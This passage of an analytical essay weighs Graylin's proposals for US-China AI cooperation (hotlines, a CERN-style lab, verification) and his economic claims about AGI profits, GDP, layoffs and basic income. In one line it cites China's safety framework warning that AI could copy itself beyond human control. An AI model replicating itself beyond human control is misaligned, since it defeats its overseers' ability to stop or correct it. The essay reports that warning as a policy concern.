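The Stag Hunt does partly fit the laboratories. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces an exchange at Davos in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other big AI company were willing. He said, "I think so." Like a stag hunter, he would cooperate if the others did. Expectations can also reinforce themselves. Xiao, writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Beyond the AI Race* that talk of a race is changing how policymakers and the public in both countries understand the relationship. In the game, such talk lowers *p*.

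### Would China slow down?

Graylin's main evidence that China would be a willing partner is that it already restrains its own developers. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that China regulates AI more than the United States and even Europe. He says Chinese rules cover the origin of training data, the labelling of AI-generated material, addictive content and chatbots that pose as romantic partners, and that laboratories are liable for harm they cause. The Cyberspace Administration of China has checked 700 or 800 models before release. Europe has postponed enforcement of key parts of its AI Act until December 2027.

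He is probably right about the United States, and right that China controls the release of models more tightly than Europe does. But "more than Europe" is otherwise too simple. Europe has a broad, foundational law on AI, which China still lacked in 2025, according to The Wire China. Graylin himself says the Chinese checks cover a model's political messaging as well as its safety, so the number of models checked is a poor measure of protection against catastrophe. Beijing's concerns have widened, though. In its updated safety framework of September 2025, it warns that AI could make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons easier to develop, and could copy itself beyond human control.

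American policy has also changed. Graylin says that after a 2026 executive order set up supposedly voluntary safeguards, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to take a model offline over cybersecurity fears and had OpenAI seek approval for each customer of one of its models. Noema reports that the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and that the company disabled them for everyone within hours. These abrupt interventions on security grounds have little in common with China's standing rules on children, deepfakes or liability.

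Graylin uses the Chinese rules to answer the objection that if America slows down, China won't, but they answer only part of it. He says regulation "really hasn't slowed them down that much", which suggests that the United States could adopt similar rules without slowing down much either. However, if the rules haven't slowed China much, they aren't evidence that it would slow down if America did, since a country can label deepfakes while training the most powerful model it can.

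### Hotlines, shared warnings and locked machines

Several of Graylin's proposals require little trust. He wants hotlines that both governments will answer, so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for the other's. He wants each government to report weaknesses it finds in the other's banks and power grids, so that engineers can fix them before criminals exploit them. He also wants a shared list of signatures, patterns that identify dangerous viruses, proteins and molecules. Synthesis machines would not make anything that matched a signature, whoever had designed it. He says all these machines come from China or the United States, so the two governments could cover most of the supply.

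The hotline is the easiest of the three. Perry World House notes that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear escalation even while they were enemies, and that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in late 2024 that only a human could launch a nuclear strike. Sharing information about software flaws is harder, since spies and soldiers use them and may prefer to keep them secret. Screening looks promising, but older machines would still be in use, and a detailed list of dangerous sequences would need protection.

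The governments could also share methods for making AI safe. Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees a balance to strike between techniques the United States would want even an adversary to adopt and techniques that might help that adversary compete. It suggests discussing general approaches to testing if technical exchanges seem too risky. It adds that future safety breakthroughs may come from China, so the United States could gain from the exchange too.

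### A CERN for AI

Graylin's most ambitious proposal is a joint research centre named after CERN, the European laboratory where many countries share the cost and results of particle physics research. *Beyond Rivalry* includes the centre in a two-track plan. Greenwood summarises the plan as competition in commercial products and defence, with cooperation on safety, standards, energy and open science, alongside help for displaced workers at home. Each side would open up gradually and respond to what the other did.

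The centre would link existing data centres into a network and train one very capable model. Companies would then adapt the model for medicine, business or other uses and compete on those products. Graylin told the Council on Foreign Relations that about a hundred laboratories are now building models within a few percent of one another. He thinks this multiplies demand for chips, energy and water a hundredfold.

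The saving would be much smaller than that. A few companies do most of the spending, and much of their equipment is used to answer users' requests, which a shared model would also have to do. Some duplication is also useful. DeepSeek found its efficient methods because it was working separately with worse chips, and a single world laboratory might never have tried them.

Graylin would train the model on a global data pool containing every country's languages, culture, science and history. He opposes "sovereign AI", models that governments build for their own countries, because he thinks training on data chosen narrowly by one country makes a model more biased. A broader pool would help with neglected languages, but someone would still have to decide how the model should answer a question about Taiwan. The pool would also need to leave out the dangerous biological data that he wants national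 laboratories to guard.

On TED Radio Hour, Graylin cited the International Space Station and the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty shows that rivals can act together against a common danger. But it only required them to give up products that industry could replace, and no country lost a military advantage by doing so. That makes it a better precedent for banning a dangerous kind of AI than for building a valuable one together.

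Other people want a joint laboratory for different reasons. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage proposes that many countries and companies pool their resources in a civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to make AI secure and safe. An article in Lawfare focuses on the balance of power. Like Triolo, it warns that the country falling behind might attack first, so it suggests that the United States and China obtain transformative AI at the same time. This reasoning assumes that AI would bring military dominance, which Graylin doubts. If he is right that no lead lasts, the laboratory would do less to prevent war, and the case for it would rest more on cost and safety.

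### Who would inspect it, and who would control it?

A joint laboratory would not stop either government from running a second, secret one. *Beyond Rivalry* calls for reciprocal transparency, but inspection would probably have to come before the laboratory, because neither side would hand over its best researchers and chips without knowing what the other had kept back. Inspection would be useful even if the laboratory never opened.

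*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes one version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of calculations used to train a model and check compliance by tracking AI chips. There are precedents for large-scale inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a Swedish research centre on disarmament. The centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems.

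Graylin argues that better methods matter more to AI progress than extra computing power. If he is right, a limit on computing power would become less effective every year. His view is a serious problem for the kind of verification his plan needs, because new methods are harder to track than chips.

The partners would own the model jointly, so theft by outsiders is a bigger problem than theft between them. Graylin writes that securing software and know-how is "almost impossible", citing reports that unauthorised people gained access to Anthropic's Mythos. A laboratory holding the world's best model would be the most attractive target. His two-track plan also leaves defence to competition, so each government could take the shared model home and adapt it for its armed forces. The laboratory could therefore make both countries more dangerous, even if it kept them evenly matched.

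The hardest choice is whether the laboratory should publish the finished model. Terrorists could download a published model, but keeping it closed would let a small group of officials control the most powerful AI in the world, the same concentration of power that Graylin fears from companies. Bostrom, whose essay appears in the same volume, argues that no structure, including a CERN-style laboratory, can fully achieve security, fairness, efficiency and legitimacy. According to Greenwood, Bostrom would rather let investors around the world buy shares in AGI companies, which the host country would regulate. That would spread the profits and be quicker to arrange, but China would have to trust American regulators.

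### The official talks

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Graylin said afterwards that keeping powerful models away from non-state attackers was a shared interest, but Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders signed nothing. Officials met in September during wider economic and trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive", and Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, described the meeting as the countries' first AI dialogue.

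Xi visited Washington later that week. He told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account reported in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Trump was less interested in new rules. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that he intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is". It also quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments".

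The governments did agree to keep talking. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), quoting Reuters, adds that they agreed to set up a communication channel on AI. This comes close to Graylin's hotline but falls far short of a shared laboratory. Meanwhile, China is pursuing cooperation on its own terms. Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, reports that Beijing aims to build alternative institutions for governing AI. Ruwitch thinks China's offers of cooperation combine some altruism with a bid for influence, and come more easily to a country that is behind.

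## What does he expect AI to do to jobs and wealth?

Graylin aims his economic argument more at the companies in the race than at the governments. He writes in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* that many heads of AI laboratories and their investors privately expect that whichever laboratory reaches AGI first will collect roughly what employers now pay white-collar workers, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. His evidence is the share prospectus of Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. The company puts its potential market at $28.5 trillion, about 80% of it in business applications. The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and information technology, so Graylin infers that the rest must be wages.

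If no such prize exists, spending hundreds of billions of dollars to reach AGI first makes little commercial sense. In the abstract of his Singapore talk, SuperAI's *Seeing past the illusion of an AGI windfall mirage*, he also blames belief in the prize for bad decisions by world leaders. That goes too far, because Aschenbrenner's case for racing is about military power, and a government that feared a Chinese superintelligence might pay for an American one even if it never earned a dollar. But private investors are paying for most of the race, so it would probably slow down if they stopped believing in the prize.

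### Why the first laboratory might not get rich

Cisco sold much of the equipment that carried the early internet. Its shares rose 236% in the 14 months from January 1999, and in March 2000 it became the world's most valuable company, worth about $555 billion. The shares then lost more than 85% of their value and did not regain their peak until December 2025. Graylin concludes that a company can be right about a technology and still lose. But the losses fell on people who bought shares near the peak. Cisco survived and made money for decades, so the comparison is a better warning to late investors than to founders of AI labs.

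His argument about prices relates more directly to profits. When he wrote, DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $0.87 per million tokens of output. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30, about 34 times as much, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 cost $25, about 29 times as much. He adds that the price of a given quality of output falls more than tenfold a year, while each new generation of models costs more to train. He compares the best models to supercars in an economy that runs on buses, cars and mopeds.

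The usual reply is the Jevons paradox, in which a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. Graylin answers that demand for anything eventually levels off, as energy use per person did in rich countries in the 1990s. Demand for AI probably will level off, but an AI lab could make a fortune before then. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that consumption of reasoning tokens, which models use to work through a problem, rose 320-fold in a year. If their price fell tenfold in that year, spending on them would still be 32 times as high.

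Anthropic's growth was already awkward for Graylin's argument in June, when its revenue was running at $44 billion a year, up from $1 billion at the start of 2025. He attributed this partly to a rush to deploy AI agents, and predicted that the novelty and customers' willingness to pay would fade. He also pointed out that cloud companies were investing in AI laboratories that then spent the money on those companies' computers.

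The slowdown has not reached Anthropic yet. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. That is about 26 times its annualized revenue. The valuation proves little, since Cisco had a huge one too, but the revenue growth counts against his prediction.

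OpenAI fits his account better. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and a fifth below its target. It lost $13.5 billion on operations in the latest quarter. Insiders blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2 accounted for 5.9% of customers' spending on direct access to models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Customers evidently feel little loyalty, as Graylin says. However, OpenAI's strongest rival for business customers is Anthropic, which also charges high prices, so OpenAI's troubles don't show that cheap models are taking the profits.

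A laboratory could also become enormously rich by capturing a small share of the white-collar wage bill. Two percent of $30 trillion is $600 billion a year, 12 times OpenAI's current revenue. Graylin gives good reasons to doubt that a laboratory would capture the full amount, but they don't rule out its capturing $600 billion.

### What 51 companies reported

Graylin expects the gains from AI to go first to the companies that use it and then, as those companies compete, to their customers. For the first step he relies on the study he wrote with Pereira and Brynjolfsson. They examined 51 AI projects at 41 organisations in seven countries, interviewing executives and project leaders for at least an hour per company and collecting internal documents where they could. They chose only projects that had succeeded and been in use for at least three months. The study therefore does not show how often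 AI projects succeed, and most of its figures come from the companies themselves, as the three acknowledge.

Pereira and colleagues found a median productivity gain of 71% where AI did at least 80% of the work alone and people checked only the exceptions. The gain was 30% where a person approved every result. The type of work may explain part of the difference, since companies gave AI more freedom on routine tasks whose errors they could correct. Technology was seldom the main obstacle. About 77% of the hardest problems involved issues like poor data, redesigning processes and persuading staff to change. Of the projects, 61% followed an earlier failure.

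Job cuts were the main effect on staffing in 45% of the study's cases. Other companies hired fewer people, moved staff to different work or kept everyone. After bringing in AI, one logistics company needed two people to process invoices instead of seven. A supermarket chain handed its purchasing to an AI system, cut waste by 40% and doubled its profit margin. The supermarket kept that gain, which fits the first step of Graylin's argument. The study has no comparable evidence that customers later paid less.

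In *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, he quotes the study's foreword: "The difference was never the AI model." The detailed results are less absolute. Companies could freely swap one model for another in 42% of cases, but considered the choice critical in 19%. For routine tasks, 71% treated models as interchangeable. For advanced tasks such as complex coding, only 18% did, and 35% called the choice critical. A laboratory with AGI would mainly sell advanced work, where the best model can still command a high price. Most of the companies also chose proprietary models, usually for their ability rather than their cost, though Pereira and colleagues expect cost to matter more as AI agents use more tokens.

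### Bread at forty cents

Musk has predicted that AI will multiply America's gross domestic product (GDP) by ten in a decade, which would take growth of about 26% a year. Graylin replies with a loaf of bread. If AI lets bakeries make ten times as much, competition will push the price from $4 to $0.40, and he says bread's contribution to GDP in dollars will collapse. For a bakery that used to sell 100 loaves, the arithmetic looks like this:

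| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Loaves sold | 100 | 1,000 |
| Price per loaf | $4.00 | $0.40 |
| Value at current prices (nominal) | $400 | $400 |
| Value at the old price (real) | $400 | $4,000 |

Nominal output stays the same on these figures; it doesn't collapse. People wouldn't want ten times as much bread, which would lower nominal output, but they would then have money left for other things. Economists measure growth with real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes, so the extra loaves would raise it. The example therefore doesn't refute Musk if he meant real growth.

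Graylin has a better answer in Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of services that machines can't speed up to become relatively expensive. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did in 1800. Suppose half the economy grew tenfold and the other half, made up of such services, didn't grow at all. Total output at the old prices would grow only 5.5-fold. For total output to grow tenfold, the first half would have to grow 19-fold. In Grace and Graylin, he uses the same idea to explain why abundance may not feel like abundance. He says care, housing, education and health will keep getting more expensive relative to other things, so a family's bills could rise even if intelligence were nearly free.

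He also cites forecasts far below Musk's. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. A gain that small would not produce the mass deflation Graylin expects or the mass unemployment he fears. He misreads another forecast. In a survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts expected growth of 5.3% a year from 2025 to 2050 if AI surpassed people at most tasks by 2030. Graylin says this would not even double the trend, but it is about three times the official long-run projection he gives, 1.7%. After 25 years, the economy would be 3.6 times its original size at the higher rate and 1.5 times at the lower one.

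Graylin thinks nominal GDP could shrink even while people become better off. He says this happens if prices fall by a larger percentage than output rises, but it can also happen when they fall by a smaller percentage, because nominal GDP is price multiplied by quantity. If prices fell 50% and output rose 60%, nominal GDP would fall 20% (0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8). Output would have to double to make up for a 50% fall in prices, and rise tenfold to make up for a 90% fall.

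A 20% fall in nominal GDP would make the American government's debt, about $39 trillion, 25% larger relative to the economy. Graylin expects the Federal Reserve to resist the fall by expanding the money supply, and concedes that a shrinking nominal GDP could be hard to sustain. Whether or not GDP shrinks, he wants governments to publish GDP-B, a measure developed by Brynjolfsson and others that includes the benefit people get from new and free goods. They estimate that better smartphone cameras alone add 0.63 percentage points a year to welfare growth.

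### The layoff trap

Lower prices are little help to people who have lost their income. Graylin takes his main warning about jobs from a mathematical model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026). The model starts from the fact that workers are also customers, so a company that lays people off reduces its competitors' sales as well as its own.

Suppose a market has ten identical firms. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $40,000 a year after the cost of the AI, but the worker then spends $50,000 less on the ten firms' products. Each firm loses a tenth of those sales, or $5,000. The firm that replaced the worker is $35,000 better off, while the other nine lose $45,000 between them. If every firm replaces one worker, each saves $40,000 but loses $50,000 in sales, leaving it $10,000 worse off. If only one firm refused, it would do worse still, losing $45,000 in sales.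 This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the firms would replace the workers even if they all foresaw the result.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax equal to the harm a firm does to the others. With *N* firms and lost spending of *ℓ* per replaced worker, the tax is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*), which comes to $45,000 here. A firm would no longer replace a worker to save $40,000, but it would to save $60,000, which exceeds the total loss of sales. A basic income would not change the firm's decision, because people would receive it whether or not they had a job. Retraining helps by raising what laid-off workers earn and spend. If their new jobs paid as well as the old ones, the trap would disappear.

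The result depends on simplifying assumptions. The basic model has one industry and one period, and the owners spend none of their extra profits on the industry's products. The trap is smaller if they spend some. Graylin himself cites a figure that the top tenth of American earners do more than 49% of consumer spending, which suggests that demand depends less on ordinary wages than the basic model assumes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that measuring in dollars understates what consumers gain when AI raises output and prices fall. Graylin treats falling prices as a reason for hope and the layoff trap as a reason for fear, but he doesn't work out how far one offsets the other.

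So far the evidence suggests that young workers are finding fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but not that demand is collapsing. Pereira and colleagues cite an analysis of American payroll records, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 16%, relative to other workers, after late 2022. They also cite an Anthropic study that found slower hiring of young people in those fields but no systematic rise in unemployment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that profits would have to fall alongside mass layoffs to confirm their theory, and that job losses have not yet been large or fast enough to test it.

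Graylin suggests three versions of the tax: a charge on each token that AI companies sell, higher taxes on data centres, and a levy on firms that lay off many workers because of AI. Only the levy is close to the tax in the model. A charge on tokens would also fall on a hospital that used AI to help its nurses, and would miss a firm that replaced its staff with a small model running on its own computers. Graylin even counts a shift to small models as a benefit of the charge. He also says the taxes would probably slow the deployment of AI, even though he thinks America should be competing with China on diffusion. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, so they see a stronger case for international coordination.

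### Would the losers revolt?

Graylin fears that unemployment and inequality could bring down governments. He cites research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Chenoweth derived the 3.5% rule from this research: no government had survived once 3.5% of its population mobilised against it at a peak event. That would be about 12 million people in the United States, and Graylin says AI will alienate far more.

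Graylin overstates the rule by extending it to all of "recorded history", since the data begin in 1900. In a 2020 paper that he cites, Chenoweth treats it as a rule of thumb and identifies two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain from 2011, where movements above the threshold failed. Graylin repeats Chenoweth's warning that authoritarian governments have become better at suppressing protest, but leaves out the exceptions. The campaigns Chenoweth studied also aimed to overthrow a government or win independence. People who want retraining or a basic income usually have a more modest aim, and in a democracy they can vote for it.

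Exposure to AI is also weak evidence that a worker will protest. Graylin cites a World Bank estimate that AI affects more than 60% of American jobs, or roughly 100 million people. Exposure means AI could do some of a person's tasks, and many of those people will keep their jobs or earn more. About one in eight of them would have to protest at the same time to reach 12 million. The economist Albert Hirschman's "tunnel effect", which Graylin also mentions, is more persuasive. Drivers stuck in a tunnel are patient while the next lane is moving, because they expect their turn to come, but they become angry if it never does. The effect explains why AI could cause political anger, but it can't be used to predict how many people would act on it.

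### From a GI Bill to Abundanism

The GI Bill of 1944 helped American veterans pay for education, training and homes. Graylin wants a version for workers displaced by AI, to give them new skills and preserve their dignity. In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* he does not say who would qualify, how much they would receive or what they would train for. His discussion of Baumol suggests nursing, childcare and teaching, where he thinks displaced workers could ease shortages and make services more affordable.

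He would also give everyone a basic income, housing, healthcare, education and an internet connection, and pay for them with the automation taxes. He doesn't estimate the cost. Giving about 265 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, not including housing or healthcare. He expects falling prices to make the programme cheaper, but he also says housing and healthcare will become relatively more expensive. The taxes would also raise less money if they prevented layoffs.

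The basic income is one of the six pillars of Abundanism, his proposed social order for a time when AI and robots make most goods very cheap. The other five are AI that advises governments, measures of value based on service and contribution instead of money, new sources of purpose for people without jobs, a system that matches goods to needs without relying on prices alone, and personalised education for all. These are mostly aspirations, though personalised education is the closest to something a government could try now. Relying less on prices would be difficult because land would still be scarce even if energy and intelligence cost almost nothing, and someone would have to decide who got the most desirable places.

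The automation tax is his most detailed remedy, because Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas supply a formula for the rate. Graylin's larger hope is that abundance will make people more cooperative. As evidence, he says bonobos became peaceful in the fertile land south of the Congo River, while their close relatives, the chimpanzees, became violent in the harsher land to the north. Those differences developed over about two million years, whereas he thinks the disruption from AI could take five to ten years.
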